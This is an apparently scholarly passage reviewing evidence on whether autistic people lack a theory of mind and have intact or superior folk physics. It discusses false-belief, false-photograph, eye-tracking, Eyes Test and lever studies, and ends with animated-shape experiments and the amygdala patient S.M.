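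In both tests the child has to remember where the ball started, notice that it has moved, and name the old place while knowing about the new one. The tests differ only in whether a camera or a person holds the outdated information. A child with a poor memory, or one who can't help pointing at the real ball, should therefore fail both.

Susan Leekam and Josef Perner in 1991, and Leslie and Laila Thaiss in 1992, gave versions of the photograph test to autistic children. Most of the children could say what the photograph would show, although they did badly on false beliefs. Typical four-year-olds in the Leslie and Thaiss study showed the reverse pattern, doing better on beliefs than on pictures, according to a textbook published by Macmillan. Since typical children found the photograph test harder than the belief test, it can't have been too easy to reveal a general weakness in the autistic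 children.

It is less clear how well the autistic children did relative to others. Baron-Cohen and colleagues call them superior to controls of the same mental age, while Samuel, Cole and colleagues (2023), in *Evidence for a Weak but Reliable Processing Advantage for False Beliefs*, describe their performance in the Leslie and Thaiss study as similar to that of typical children. Either result would distinguish understanding photographs from understanding beliefs, but only superior performance would suggest an advantage. A camera test is also a rather odd measure of folk physics, since a child can pass it without knowing anything about forces or motion.

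If people have a dedicated mechanism for beliefs, adults who pass both tests easily should still judge beliefs faster than photographs. Samuel and colleagues had 136 adults watch films in which a woman puts a gift in a drawer, photographs it and leaves. In some films, a man then moves the gift. The adults pressed a key to show where the woman thought the gift was or where it would appear in the photograph. When the gift had moved, they took 1,035 milliseconds on average to judge the belief and 1,098 to judge the photograph. The difference was reliable across the four experiments combined, but in only two of them individually. Samuel and colleagues accept that practice could explain it, since people spend much more of their lives working out what others think than what photographs show.

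Perner and Leekam have both raised a deeper problem with the photograph test. The "false" photograph accurately shows where the ball was when Sally pressed the button, whereas Sally's belief is about where the ball is *now*, and it is wrong. Autistic children might therefore pass the photograph test and fail the belief test because outdated records are easier to understand than misrepresentations, whether or not a mind is involved.

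To separate these explanations, researchers needed an object that represents the present incorrectly, such as an outdated signpost. If a sign points to a parked ice-cream van and the van then moves elsewhere, the unchanged sign gives the wrong location, much as Sally's memory does. If autistic children have difficulty only with understanding minds, they should pass a test about the sign.

In 2014, Iao and Leekam compared false-belief, false-sign and false-photograph tests, using both spoken and non-verbal versions. Typical children of about five did equally well on false signs and false beliefs, but the photograph test gave different results. Autistic children had difficulty with both signs and beliefs, and neither their language nor their executive function (the ability to plan, hold things in mind and suppress a first response) explained this. Iao and Leekam concluded that autistic children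 may not have a problem specific to theory of mind.

Defenders of Leslie's view could answer that a sign means something only because people put signs up to tell each other things, so a child might need some folk psychology to read one. In 2005, Dermot Bowler and colleagues had partly removed people from the task by asking children where a train would go when a signal was right or wrong. Scores on this mechanical test correlated with false-belief scores among autistic children, children with intellectual disabilities and typical children alike, even after allowing for verbal mental age. One could still object that railway signals are conventions too. But if a "theory of mind" mechanism also has to handle signs and signals, it looks less like a device for understanding minds, and the photograph results can no longer support as strong a conclusion as Leslie and Thaiss drew from them.

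### Autistic people who pass

Four of the 20 autistic children passed the original test. Frith and colleagues then tested 47 able autistic children aged 8 to 19 to find out which ones pass. All but one of those who passed were at least eleven and a half and had a verbal mental age of at least five and a half. Most had a mental age well over eight, and some older and abler children still failed. In 1995, Francesca Happé pooled data on autistic and other children and estimated that an autistic child needs a verbal mental age of about nine to have an even chance of passing, compared with about four for a typical child.

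Frith and colleagues doubted that autistic children who passed belief tests late had acquired the normal ability. Many of these children failed a "second-order" test, which asks what John thinks that Mary thinks, although children with Down's syndrome could pass it. Frith and colleagues suspected that the autistic children had worked out a rule such as "people who did not see a change behave as if they don't know about it". They quote an able autistic man who complained that other people seemed to have "a special sense" for reading thoughts.

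Some autistic people also pass the second-order test, including 11 of 15 adults with Asperger syndrome in a study Bowler reported in 1992. In *The Cognitive Neuroscience of Autism*, Baron-Cohen gives the usual reply that such people need a test suited to their age. They may still struggle with stories about bluff and double bluff, or with recognizing when a character has said the wrong thing. In his view, the difficulty appears universal when the tests are sensitive enough.

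The reply is reasonable up to a point, because passing an easy test does not show normal ability, just as hearing a fire alarm does not show normal hearing. But a researcher who explains every success by a learned rule, and responds with a harder test, can keep the theory whatever the results. Harder tests also tend to be longer and wordier, so they bring back the doubts about language and attention that the photograph test was meant to settle. Baron-Cohen does report one prediction of Frith's that could prove false. If theory of mind develops late in every autistic person, even a child with Asperger syndrome should fail the false-belief test at four, the usual age for passing, though he might pass it at six. This claim about delay is much weaker than the claim that autistic people *lack* a theory of mind.

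In *Autism* (1994), Frith and Happé themselves accepted that the theory could not explain why some autistic people consistently pass false-belief tests, or why autistic people show unusual strengths and weaknesses on non-social tasks. They suggested that autism might also involve a weaker tendency to pull details together into a whole.

### Language, conversation and other groups who fail

Many children who are not autistic also fail belief tests at the mental age when children usually pass, which may count against the idea that autistic children fail because of a fault in a mind-reading mechanism. In 1995, Candida Peterson and Michael Siegal gave a Sally–Anne test to 26 deaf Australian children aged 8 to 13, and about two thirds failed. Most deaf children have hearing parents who are not fluent in sign, so they miss a lot of everyday talk about what people think and want. In 2002, Tyron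 Woolfe, Stephen Want and Siegal found that deaf children who learn to sign from deaf parents do much better. It is implausible that the parents' signing repairs a damaged module, so the deaf children who failed seem to have lacked conversation.

Nurit Yirmiya and colleagues combined the available studies in 1998 and found that people with intellectual disabilities also did worse than typical children on theory-of-mind tests, though not as badly as autistic people. A defender of the broken-mechanism account can reply that failure may have several causes, and that deaf children fail for a different reason. That is fair, but it means that a failed false-belief test does not by itself show that a mechanism is broken.

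Michael Rutter and Anthony Bailey raised a related objection about timing. Typical children pass false-belief tests at about four, but autism is present much earlier, so a theory-of-mind deficit can hardly be its core. Baron-Cohen replies that theory of mind has precursors in infancy, above all joint attention, in which a child follows someone's gaze or points to share an interest. He describes a study in which health visitors screened 16,000 children at 18 months. Only 12 lacked both joint attention and pretend play, and 11 of those turned out to be on the autism spectrum.

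This is an impressive hit rate, but when Gillian Baird and colleagues followed up the same population in 2000, they found that the screen had picked out only 19 of 50 children with childhood autism. The result also fits the idea of a single general learner fairly well, since a toddler who seldom follows other people's gaze will learn less about what those people see and know.

Morton Ann Gernsbacher and Melanie Yergeau make the broadest case against the theory-of-mind account in a 2019 review, *Empirical Failures of the Claim That Autistic People Lack a Theory of Mind*. They argue that failing theory-of-mind tests is neither specific to autistic people nor universal among them, and that several well-known findings did not replicate. They also gather many results in which different tests do not correlate with one another, or do not predict autistic traits, empathy or how people behave with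 others. If this is right, it is doubtful that the tests measure a single thing, and "theory of mind" could not name a single damaged part of the mind.

Baron-Cohen had already answered an earlier version of this complaint. He cites a 1994 study by Frith, Happé and Fran Siddons, which found strong correlations between theory-of-mind scores and the particular social skills that need mind-reading. Average scores also support him. In 2019, Lara Velikonja and colleagues combined 75 studies of autistic adults and found that, of the many kinds of thinking they compared, theory of mind showed the largest gap between autistic and non-autistic adults, at about 1.1 standard deviations. If scores are normally distributed, about one in seven autistic adults would still do better than the average non-autistic adult.

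Eya-Mist Rødgaard and colleagues (2019) reviewed published meta-analyses and found that the differences between autistic and non-autistic people had shrunk over time on most of the measures they examined, including theory of mind. They found no such trend for schizophrenia. They attribute the change to doctors now diagnosing autism in people who differ much less from everyone else. In 1991, Frith and colleagues estimated that classic autism occurred in 2 to 5 of every 10,000 births. In 2025, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention reported that about one in 31 eight-year-olds had an autism diagnosis. Early studies may also have exaggerated the differences, as small early studies tend to. Either way, results from the 20 autistic children tested in 1985 are weak evidence of what most autistic people can do today.

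The argument for two separate systems can survive these findings. It requires evidence that some people have a specific impairment in folk psychology, but not that every autistic person does. The false-sign results are a bigger problem for the argument than the fact that some autistic people pass belief tests, because they cast doubt on whether the impairment is specific.

### Where people look

If able autistic people pass false-belief tests by deliberate reasoning, they might fail a test that doesn't prompt them to reason. In 2009, Atsushi Senju, Frith and colleagues tracked adults' eyes as they watched a film of someone with a false belief about where a toy is, without asking them any questions. Typical adults tended to look in advance at the place where the person would wrongly search. Adults with Asperger syndrome did not, although they passed spoken false-belief tests. In The Transmitter's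 *Eye-tracking brings focus to 'theory of mind'*, Frith called this "the missing piece of the puzzle" because it showed that the intuitive, spontaneous part of theory of mind was the part that did not work.

Later studies have weakened this evidence. Senju's film belongs to the same family of tests that Kampis and colleagues failed to replicate with two-year-olds. Results with adults are little better. Louisa Kulke and colleagues (2018) repeated four influential gaze tests of false belief with the original materials. Only one worked, and it stopped working when they removed some flaws in its design. Scores on the four tests did not correlate with one another. Because typical people do not pass these tests reliably, the tests are weak evidence of a difficulty in autistic people. Tobias Schuwerk and colleagues (2015) also found that the difference between autistic and other adults faded once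 both had seen how the scene ended.

Ellis, Moss and colleagues (2025), in *Evidence of spontaneous mentalizing in children*, used a longer version of the test, with several films instead of one. They compared autistic and neurotypical children with two groups who often have autistic traits, children with Cornelia de Lange syndrome and boys with fragile X syndrome. Both syndromes are genetic and usually involve intellectual disability. If spoken tests are too demanding for these children, a test without words might reveal understanding that spoken tests miss.

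All the children heard three false-belief stories, including Sally–Anne, and scored up to six points for their answers and explanations. They also watched films in which a puppet puts an object in one of two boxes while a woman looks on. She turns away, the puppet removes the object from the scene, and she turns back. Two windows then light up and a chime sounds, which the children have learned means she is about to reach for something. A child who keeps track of her belief should look at the box where she last saw the object. Because the object is gone, the child does not have to resist looking at its real location.

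| Group | Children | Spoken false-belief tests | Gaze reliably towards the right box? | Children at or below chance on the gaze test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurotypical | 34 | highest scores | yes | 12 (35%) |
| Autistic | 22 | lower | no | 14 (64%) |
| Fragile X | 9 | lower, mostly at the bottom | no | 4 (44%) |
| Cornelia de Lange | 9 | lower, mostly at the bottom | no | 2 (22%) |

The autistic children did worse on the gaze test than each of the other three groups. They had no trouble anticipating where the woman would reach in the practice films, so they evidently understood what the chime meant. Ellis and colleagues infer that the basic, automatic part of mind-reading develops differently in autistic children. They think children with the two syndromes do have this part and fail the spoken tests for other reasons, such as poor working memory or shyness with a stranger.

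I would not rely on the second half of that. Neither syndrome group beat chance. Each group had only nine children, because the pandemic cut recruitment short, so this doesn't show that they lack the ability, but it is weak evidence for the title's claim that they have it. Also, only one box ever held the object in the false-belief films, so a child could look at the correct box just because the object had been there. Ellis and colleagues included true-belief films, in which the object moved between boxes while the woman watched, and these could have helped to show whether children were looking there for that reason. But even the neurotypical children did not reliably look at the correct box in those films, and the researchers left the true-belief films out of the comparison.

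The spoken results are probably more informative. Among autistic children, spoken scores rose with vocabulary but had no relation to age, which fits the idea that they use language to work out the answer. Gaze scores had no relation to vocabulary in any group. Vocabulary can't fully explain the spoken scores, however, because eleven of the 18 children with a genetic syndrome knew as many words as a typical child of five or older, and eight of those eleven scored zero.

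### Misunderstanding in both directions

All these tests treat the autistic person as the one who might misunderstand. Damian Milton, an autistic sociologist, objected to this in 2012, describing a "double empathy problem". He argued that when an autistic and a non-autistic person fail to understand each other, both contribute to the failure, because each has trouble imagining how the world seems to someone so different. Non-autistic people rarely notice their part in this, because most of the people they meet are like themselves.

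There is some experimental support for this. Elizabeth Sheppard and colleagues (2016) filmed autistic and non-autistic people reacting to small events, such as hearing a joke or a compliment, and found that non-autistic viewers were worse at telling what had happened to the autistic people. Catherine Crompton and colleagues (2020) had adults pass a story from person to person along a chain. Autistic chains kept as much of the story as non-autistic ones, and mixed chains lost more. But when Crompton's group ran a much larger version with 311 people, published in 2025, all three kinds of chain did about equally well. The newer result still goes against the idea that autistic people are generally poor at passing on information, but it doesn't show that mixing the groups makes things worse.

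Milton's argument complicates Greene and Cohen's case. The natural explanation for Sheppard's results is that non-autistic people have had little practice with autistic faces and habits, and nobody infers from the results that non-autistic people have a damaged theory-of-mind mechanism. If that explanation is right, an autistic person's misreading of a non-autistic colleague is not good evidence of a damaged mechanism either. The same doubt applies to tests that depend on reading ordinary expressions or knowing what counts as rude.

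The objection that autistic people are unfamiliar with other people's ways applies less to the Sally–Anne test. Sally is a doll, and where she will look depends on what she has seen and hardly at all on whether she thinks like an autistic or a non-autistic person. Such unfamiliarity therefore doesn't readily explain why an autistic child points to the box, where the marble really is.

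## Whether autistic people have intact or superior folk physics

A child who fails a false-belief test might reason well or badly about levers and falling objects. Greene and Cohen write that autistic people do very well at such problems. Their argument depends on autistic people doing better than a fair comparison group, not just as well, because only then would each group outscore the other on one kind of problem.

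Baron-Cohen (1997) argued in *Are Children with Autism Superior at Folk Physics?* that they are. He cited clinical accounts of children fascinated by burglar alarms, washing machines and drainpipes, along with experiments such as the picture stories and the photograph test. He also cited findings that autistic children can tell machines such as vacuum cleaners from living things such as mice, and that they learn to search for hidden objects at the usual age. Those last two findings indicate only ordinary competence.

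Baron-Cohen used "folk physics" both narrowly, to mean understanding physical causes, and broadly, to cover everything about the physical world that doesn't involve minds, including the weather and the classification of lizards. Greene and Cohen's argument is about the narrow sense, since a child can know the names of many lizards without knowing which way a lever will move.

### Fifteen boys from one school

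In 2001, Baron-Cohen and colleagues tested the claim on 15 boys with Asperger syndrome. All of them attended what was then the UK's only residential school for children with the condition. Their average IQ was 97.

The physics test had 20 multiple-choice questions based on drawings. Physics teachers at the children's schools confirmed that they had not taught the problems, and the researchers judged that everyday experience was enough to solve them. About 90% of the comparison children answered the easiest question correctly, but only 13% got the hardest one right.

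The folk-psychology test was a children's version of Reading the Mind in the Eyes, usually called the Eyes Test. The boys saw 28 photographs of the area around a person's eyes and picked one of four words for what the person was thinking or feeling. For one photograph, the correct answer was "sure about something" and the alternatives were "surprised", "joking" and "happy". The boys also judged whether each person was male or female, as a check that they were attending to the eyes, and they got nearly all of these right.

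| Group | Children | Average age | Physics test (out of 20) | Eyes Test (out of 28) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boys with Asperger syndrome | 15 | 13.4 | 16.3 | 12.6 |
| Comparison boys, older | 63 | 12.4 | 10.6 | not tested |
| Comparison girls, older | 40 | 12.8 | 9.9 | not tested |
| Comparison children, 10–12 | 19 | about 11 | not tested | boys 20.2, girls 21.0 |
| Comparison children, 8–10 | 14 | about 9 | not tested | boys 18.1, girls 17.7 |
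| Comparison children, 6–8 | 20 | about 7 | not tested | boys 14.6, girls 12.5 |

The boys with Asperger syndrome scored 5.7 points higher than the comparison boys on the physics test, a difference of about two standard deviations. If scores are normally distributed, the average boy in the Asperger group would score higher than about 98% of the comparison boys. On the Eyes Test, the Asperger group did about as well as children half their age.

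The two tests used different comparison children, which is an obvious flaw but a less serious one than it seems. The boys with Asperger syndrome scored higher than twelve-year-olds on the physics test and lower than eleven-year-olds on the test of reading mental states from the eyes. One general ability could explain both results only if the twelve-year-olds had much less of it than the eleven-year-olds. This is unlikely, though we can't rule it out because nobody gave the comparison children an IQ test. The scores therefore show the crossed pattern that Greene and Cohen need.

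A difference in IQ can't easily explain the physics result either, although the comparison children's IQ scores are missing. The boys with Asperger syndrome had average IQs, so the comparison children's IQs would have had to be far below average to account for a gap of two standard deviations. The boys with Asperger syndrome were also up to a year older, which probably helped them a little.

A more serious problem is that 15 boys from one school may not represent autistic people in general. Their difficulties had been severe enough to disrupt their earlier schooling and family lives. Their strong interests included tanks, explosives, electricity, relativity, vehicles and machines. Boys who spend their free time on such things should do well on a test about how things work, whether or not autism gives them any special aptitude.

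To show that the boys were not just good at visual puzzles in general, Baron-Cohen and colleagues gave them Raven's Coloured Matrices, in which a child picks the piece that completes a pattern. The boys scored at the level expected for their mental age. However, that version of the test is mainly for younger children, so thirteen-year-olds who are unusually good at such puzzles can't score much higher than others their age.

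### The negative correlation

Among the 15 boys, those who did better at physics tended to do worse on the Eyes Test. The correlation was −0.63, and Baron-Cohen and colleagues report a p-value of 0.001. A p-value is the probability of getting a correlation at least this strong by chance if the two abilities are really unrelated. It can be recalculated from the correlation, r, and the number of boys, n:

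t = r × √(n − 2) / √(1 − r²) = −0.63 × √13 / √(1 − 0.397) ≈ −2.92

With 13 degrees of freedom, a t of this size has a two-sided p-value of about 0.012, roughly twelve times the reported figure. The correlation is still significant at the usual 0.05 level. But the estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.86 to −0.17, so the true correlation could be very strong or quite weak.

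Baron-Cohen and colleagues say they based their experiments on a model in which the brain has at least two independent modes of causal thinking. But if the abilities were independent, their correlation should be near zero, so the observed negative correlation fits a trade-off better.

The 1997 paper offers a plausible explanation for such a trade-off. Baron-Cohen suggests that a child who finds people hard to understand will spend less time with them and more with objects, and will become an expert on objects through practice. The children who find people hardest to understand should then get the most practice with objects. This difference in practice would also explain why the boys scored higher than other children on folk physics and lower on folk psychology, even if a single general learning system handles both.

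The way children come to be diagnosed could also have produced the correlation. Suppose clinicians are more likely to diagnose Asperger syndrome when a child's social difficulties and technical interests are striking in combination. A boy with milder social difficulties would then need stronger technical interests to get the diagnosis. Among diagnosed boys, the two would be negatively related even if they were unrelated among boys in general.

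### What the Eyes Test measures

The Eyes Test has problems that affect both the group difference and the correlation. Baron-Cohen and colleagues started with 36 photographs. They removed eight, keeping a photograph only if more than half of the 19 comparison children aged 10 to 12 chose the intended word and no other word was too popular. The same 19 children then served as the oldest comparison group, so this selection inflated their average score.

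The selection also means that a child scores well by agreeing with typical ten- to twelve-year-olds, and there is no independent record of what the people in the photographs were thinking. Milton's objection therefore applies, because an autistic boy could read autistic faces well and still disagree with the majority about these faces.

Baron-Cohen and colleagues also use too low a threshold for beating chance. They count a score of 9 or more as better than guessing and report that only two of the boys with Asperger syndrome scored lower. But someone who guesses on all 28 photographs, choosing from four words each time, will score 9 or more about one time in four. Beating chance at the 5% level requires a score of 12. The boys averaged 12.6 with a standard deviation of 3.3, so perhaps a third of them scored too low to rule out guessing. Guessing usually pulls a correlation towards zero, so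 a correlation as strong as −0.63 between two tests, one of them this noisy, is more likely to be an overestimate than an underestimate.

Later researchers questioned whether the adult version of the Eyes Test measures theory of mind at all. Many autistic people also have alexithymia, difficulty identifying and describing one's own emotions, which makes it harder to recognize emotions in faces. In 2016, Bethany Oakley and colleagues compared autistic adults with non-autistic adults who had similar levels of alexithymia. The two groups did equally well on the Eyes Test, but the autistic adults did worse at answering questions about the thoughts and feelings of characters in a film. This suggests that the Eyes Test mostly measures emotion recognition, and that autistic people have some difficulty understanding mental states that it doesn't measure.

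Wendy Higgins and colleagues (2024) reviewed 1,461 studies that had used the Eyes Test and found that 63% reported no evidence that its scores were valid. The evidence that the others reported often fell short of accepted standards. The case for a difficulty in folk psychology doesn't depend on the Eyes Test, because belief tests and stories also support it. But the 2001 correlation does, because the Eyes Test was the only measure it compared with folk physics.

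### Other tests of physical reasoning

*Intuitive Psychology and Physics Among Children with Autism and Typically Developing Children* (Binnie and Williams, 2003) provides the best support from another laboratory for superior folk physics. Binnie and Williams gave three tasks, each with a psychological and a physical version, to autistic children, other children of the same age, and typical preschoolers, seven-year-olds and ten-year-olds. On a multiple-choice task, the autistic children did worse than expected on the psychological questions and better than every other group on the physical ones. This is a fairer test than the 1986 picture-story study, which had no comparison group of the same age.

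The autistic children also preferred physical explanations for new events, even when the events were psychological. That preference makes the multiple-choice scores harder to interpret. A child who tends to choose the physical answer regardless of the question will do well when that answer is right and badly when it is wrong, even if the child understands physics no better than other children.

In 1999, the Cambridge group described three very able people with Asperger syndrome: a physics student, a computer science student and a professor of mathematics who had won the Fields Medal, one of the subject's highest honours. All three had trouble reading mental states from photographs of eyes, but they could judge gender from the same photographs and had no trouble with a folk-physics test. The researchers concluded that theory of mind is independent of IQ and of reasoning about the physical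 world. The cases show that high intelligence doesn't guarantee a good score on the eyes test, but they can't show that autism improves folk physics, because we would expect a physics student to do well on the folk-physics test anyway.

A larger study from the same laboratory is much less favourable to the claim of superiority. *Empathising and Systemising in Adults with and without Asperger Syndrome* (Lawson, Baron-Cohen and Wheelwright, 2004) compared 18 men with Asperger syndrome, 44 other men and 45 women. This time the researchers measured everyone's IQ, and the group averages were between 112 and 117.

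The physical test consisted of 40 diagrams of connected levers. For each one, participants had to predict where two other parts would end up if one lever moved in a given direction, choosing from five answers. In the social test, they read ten short stories and had to find the 20 remarks by characters that could upset someone. They did both tests at home with no time limit.

| Group | Lever diagrams (out of 40) | Upsetting remarks found (out of 20) |
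|---|---|---|
| Men with Asperger syndrome | 28.2 | 9.2 |
| Other men | 28.0 | 12.0 |
| Women | 16.2 | 13.6 |

The men with Asperger syndrome were worse than the other men at identifying upsetting remarks and did no better on the lever test. The 95% confidence interval for the lever-score difference runs from about 6 points below the other men to 7 points above, or a little over half a standard deviation either way. This range is consistent with a modest advantage but not with one as large as the two standard deviations found in 2001.

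The negative correlation also disappeared. Among the men with Asperger syndrome, the two tests correlated at +0.33, which was not significant, and the correlations in the other groups were close to zero. Chance would not easily explain the difference between the boys' correlation of −0.63 and the men's +0.33 (p is about 0.005), so the trade-off does not seem to be a general feature of Asperger syndrome. However, the tests and age groups were different, and both samples were tiny.

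Lawson and colleagues also sorted people by the gap between their standardized scores on the two tests. By this measure, 30% of the men with Asperger syndrome had an "extreme systemising" style, compared with 11% of the other men and none of the women. The two groups of men had nearly the same average on the lever test, so the men with Asperger syndrome had larger gaps mostly because their social scores were lower, not because they had the special gift for mechanical systems that the label suggests.

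Lawson and colleagues argue that a harder social test can't by itself explain the results, because the women scored higher than both groups of men on the social test and lower on the mechanical one. They are right, but this crossed pattern proves little about separate systems. The women may just have had less practice with levers and pulleys, and few people would take a 12-point gap as evidence that their folk-physics mechanism is damaged. Lawson and colleagues acknowledge that upbringing and schooling could contribute to the difference, though they think biology does too.

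More recent studies have also found autistic people equal to others in physical reasoning. In 2021, researchers in Montreal reported that autistic and neurotypical children did equally well on tests of naive physics and naive biology. The autistic children did worse only on an implicit false-belief test, which does not ask the child for an answer. Scores on that test were unrelated to scores on the other two. The abilities could be independent, or the belief test could be unreliable, since implicit tests of belief have often failed to replicate.

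Liu (2024), in *Adolescents with autism spectrum disorder exhibit intact physical causal inference*, tested 32 autistic and 33 typical adolescents in Taiwan. The adolescents looked at photographs of everyday scenes, each with a young man and a young woman, and said whether what happened was accidental or deliberate. Liu counts the accidents as tests of physical inference and the deliberate acts as tests of understanding intentions. On the accidents, the autistic group scored 12.47 out of 13 and the typical group 12.46. On the deliberate acts, the autistic group scored 10.37 and the typical group 12.00.

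Both groups scored so close to full marks on the accidents that Liu's test could not have detected superior physical reasoning, and it might have missed a mild weakness too. It also tests very little physics, because a participant has to recognize that nobody meant something to happen but doesn't have to predict what an object will do. Because "accident" was the right answer to every physical item, someone who chose "accident" whenever in doubt would do well on the physical items and badly on the others.

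These tests moderately support the view that autistic people of average or high intelligence have *intact* folk physics. The evidence that it is superior comes mainly from the study of 15 boys and from Binnie and Williams, and the one study that gave a difficult mechanical test to adults of known IQ did not confirm that superiority. Hardly any of this research included autistic people with an intellectual disability, so Greene and Cohen's statement about autistic people in general goes well beyond the evidence.

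### Interests, engineers and questionnaires

Much of the other evidence for superior folk physics concerns what autistic people like. In *'Obsessions' in children with autism or Asperger syndrome*, Baron-Cohen and Wheelwright (1999) asked parents about their autistic children's strong interests and received 92 replies. They compared these children with 33 who had Tourette syndrome, which causes involuntary movements and sounds. The autistic children's interests were more often about how things work and less often about people.

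Later surveys partly support this. Nowell (2019) compared autistic and typical children aged 6 to 10. Parents reported similar numbers of interests for both groups, but more non-social interests for the autistic children. Autistic boys were more likely than autistic girls to have a main interest in physics, while the girls' main interests were mostly in television or psychology. An interest in physics may therefore be more typical of autistic boys than of autistic children in general. In a much larger survey, parents of 1,992 autistic children most often listed television, objects and music, though an interest in television is not evidence of how well a child understands forces.

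Baron-Cohen concedes that being fascinated by a machine doesn't necessarily mean understanding it, although he thinks most of the clinical stories show both. The stories are a poor guide to how common such understanding is, because parents and doctors are more likely to write about a boy who can explain a washing machine than about one who just likes to watch it spin.

The evidence from families is even more indirect. In a study of about 1,000 families, 12.5% of the fathers of autistic children were engineers, compared with 5.6% of other fathers. Among grandfathers, the figures were 10.6% and 5.0%. Baron-Cohen reasoned that if autism runs in families and brings a talent for folk physics, autistic people's relatives should often have jobs in which that talent is useful and poor folk psychology does little harm.

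In a 1998 reply, Jarrold and Routh reanalysed the data and found that the fathers of autistic children were also more likely to be accountants or scientists. They pointed out that the sample might just contain too many professional families. Such families may have been better placed at the time to get a diagnosis, or more willing to fill in a survey. This can't be the whole explanation, because only 2.6% of the fathers of autistic children were social workers, compared with 5.0% of the others. But accountants have little need of folk physics. A father's job also depends on his education and opportunities, and most of the autistic children had no engineer among their fathers and grandfathers.

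Baron-Cohen and colleagues also cite a survey of Cambridge students, in which those studying physics, engineering or mathematics reported autism in their families six times as often as those studying literature. The two groups did not differ in how often they reported schizophrenia, anorexia or the other conditions in the survey, so the science students were not just readier to report illness in the family. Like the survey of fathers, this survey suggests that autism and technical careers run in the same families, but it can't show what the autistic relatives understand about moving objects.

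Findings like these led Baron-Cohen to replace folk psychology and folk physics with two broader dimensions. Lawson and colleagues define "empathising" as the drive to identify other people's thoughts and feelings and to respond to them appropriately. "Systemising" is the drive to analyse and build systems, which can be anything from a machine or a coastline to a branch of mathematics or a tax code. According to empathising-systemising theory, autistic people have a weaker capacity for empathising and an intact or stronger capacity for systemising.

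Questionnaire research has supported the theory. In 2018, David Greenberg and colleagues analysed online answers from more than 670,000 people, over 36,000 of whom reported an autism diagnosis. On average, the autistic respondents scored higher on systemizing and lower on empathizing than the others. The sample was too large for chance to explain the difference, but the respondents chose to take part and rated themselves.

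However, these results have two weaknesses as evidence about folk physics. First, systemizing is broader than folk physics, and someone who loves sorting records by label and year may have no interest in levers. Second, the questionnaires measure how much people enjoy or care about systems. A person can strongly agree, for example, that they would want to know a car's engine capacity before buying it and still be wrong about how the engine works.

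In 2003, Baron-Cohen and others found that adults on the autism spectrum scored higher than other adults on the systemizing questionnaire, which measures the drive to understand systems. In 2004, Lawson and colleagues found that men with Asperger syndrome did no better than other men at predicting how levers move. The two studies did not have all the same participants, but together they suggest that a stronger drive need not produce greater skill with physical systems.

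### Attention to detail

When autistic people do better on a physics test, the reason may be that some of them are unusually good at picking out details, rather than that they understand physics better. Baron-Cohen reports that able autistic adults were faster than other adults on the Embedded Figures Test, which involves finding a simple shape hidden in a complicated drawing. Frith and Happé's suggestion that autism involves a weaker tendency to pull details together into a whole would explain this. Being good at picking out details might also help someone notice which way a gear turns or where a rope is attached.

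In *The Cognitive Neuroscience of Autism*, Baron-Cohen suggests that superior folk physics could explain autistic people's attention to detail. In the 2001 study, he and his colleagues accept that the reverse might be true, with attention to detail explaining superior folk physics. They call this "a strong possibility" and recommend testing it directly. If it is right, the boys' physics scores are evidence of a general tendency to notice detail rather than of a system for understanding matter.

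Lawson and colleagues object that attention to detail isn't enough to solve the lever diagrams, because a person has to combine the movements of all the parts to work out where the last one will go. They add that the men with Asperger syndrome had the highest average on that test, which a weak grasp of the whole would not predict. But these men averaged only 0.18 points more than the other men. Their scores show that they could put details together when the task required it, but such a small difference doesn't show that they had an advantage in physics for attention to detail to explain.

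In 2014, Anne Muth and colleagues combined the available studies and found that autistic people did better than others on two tests of attention to detail. They were ahead by about a quarter of a standard deviation on embedded figures and about a third on block design, which involves copying a pattern with coloured blocks. The boys in the 2001 study were ahead in physics by two standard deviations. Unless their eye for detail was far sharper than is usual among autistic people, it can explain only a small part of their lead. Years of reading about tanks and electricity could easily have contributed more.

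A study could separate these explanations by giving autistic and non-autistic children of the same age and IQ the physics test, a test of attention to detail and a questionnaire about hobbies. If the autistic children did no better than non-autistic children who were equally keen on machines, practice would probably explain their advantage. If they still did better after allowing for both hobbies and attention to detail, that would be much better evidence of superior folk physics than any Greene and Cohen had in 2004. The Autism Research Centre still offers the 2001 test on its *Intuitive Physics Test* page, in English, Arabic, Bulgarian and Slovak.

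## Animated shapes, brain damage and Williams syndrome

If autistic people's folk physics is intact but no better than other people's, autism provides only half of a double dissociation. The other half has to come from people who do badly at folk physics but well at folk psychology. Adults with Williams syndrome are the best-known candidates. Brain damage could in principle provide either half, and Greene and Cohen's example is a patient who described Heider and Simmel's film in asocial terms.

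### What people see in the film

The film runs for about two and a half minutes. Its three shapes move in and around a rectangle with a flap that opens and shuts like a door, and at the end the big triangle breaks the rectangle apart. Heider and Simmel asked a first group of 34 students just to write down what happened, and only one described the film purely in geometric terms. They asked another 36 students about the shapes' personalities. According to Scientific American's *Animating Anthropomorphism*, 35 of them thought the big triangle was mean, and all of them called it "he". The first result is more impressive, because the researchers' questions to the second group already treated the triangle as a sort of person.

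*When shapes are more than shapes*, a 2023 review, describes newer films of 13 to 23 seconds in which shapes act out a wide range of social plots, not only fights.

Greene and Cohen take the social reading of the shapes to be automatic, and treat it as a sign of a specialised system. A simpler possibility is that a single general reasoning system produces this reading by selecting the best explanation. The shapes start, stop and swerve with nothing touching them, so "he's chasing her" explains their movements far better than contact and force do.

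### A patient who described only the shapes

Greene and Cohen's patient is known as S.M. A rare genetic disease had destroyed almost all of her amygdala on both sides. In a study published in 2004, Heberlein and Ralph Adolphs showed her the film, and she named the shapes and reported which ones went into and came out of the rectangle. People with no brain damage talked about what the shapes wanted and felt. People with damage to the orbitofrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, did too, so brain damage in general doesn't explain her answer.

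Greene and Cohen overstate the result when they call her "blind" to the human drama. Waytz, Cacioppo and colleagues, in *Anthropomorphizing without Social Cues Requires the Basolateral Amygdala*, point out that she gave human descriptions once Heberlein and Adolphs asked questions that treated the shapes as people. She also described a dog in human terms. She evidently had the concepts and vocabulary but did not apply them to the shapes unprompted. If the damage had destroyed a system for understanding minds, prompting should not have helped much.

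Adolphs thinks her problem is one of attention. *How do we know the minds of others?* (Adolphs, 2006) describes an experiment which found that she could not recognize fear in faces because she didn't look at the eyes, which are the best clue to fear. When the experimenters told her to look there, she recognized fear normally, but only for as long as that part of the experiment lasted. Adolphs infers that the amygdala helps people seek out social information. On this account her folk psychology is intact, but she lacks something that would normally trigger it.

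S.M. shows that a person can see the shapes clearly and know plenty about minds, yet still not describe the film in social terms. A single case can't show how often amygdala damage has this effect, or that the damage caused it here. One of Heider and Simmel's students, who presumably had a healthy amygdala, also described the film in geometric terms.

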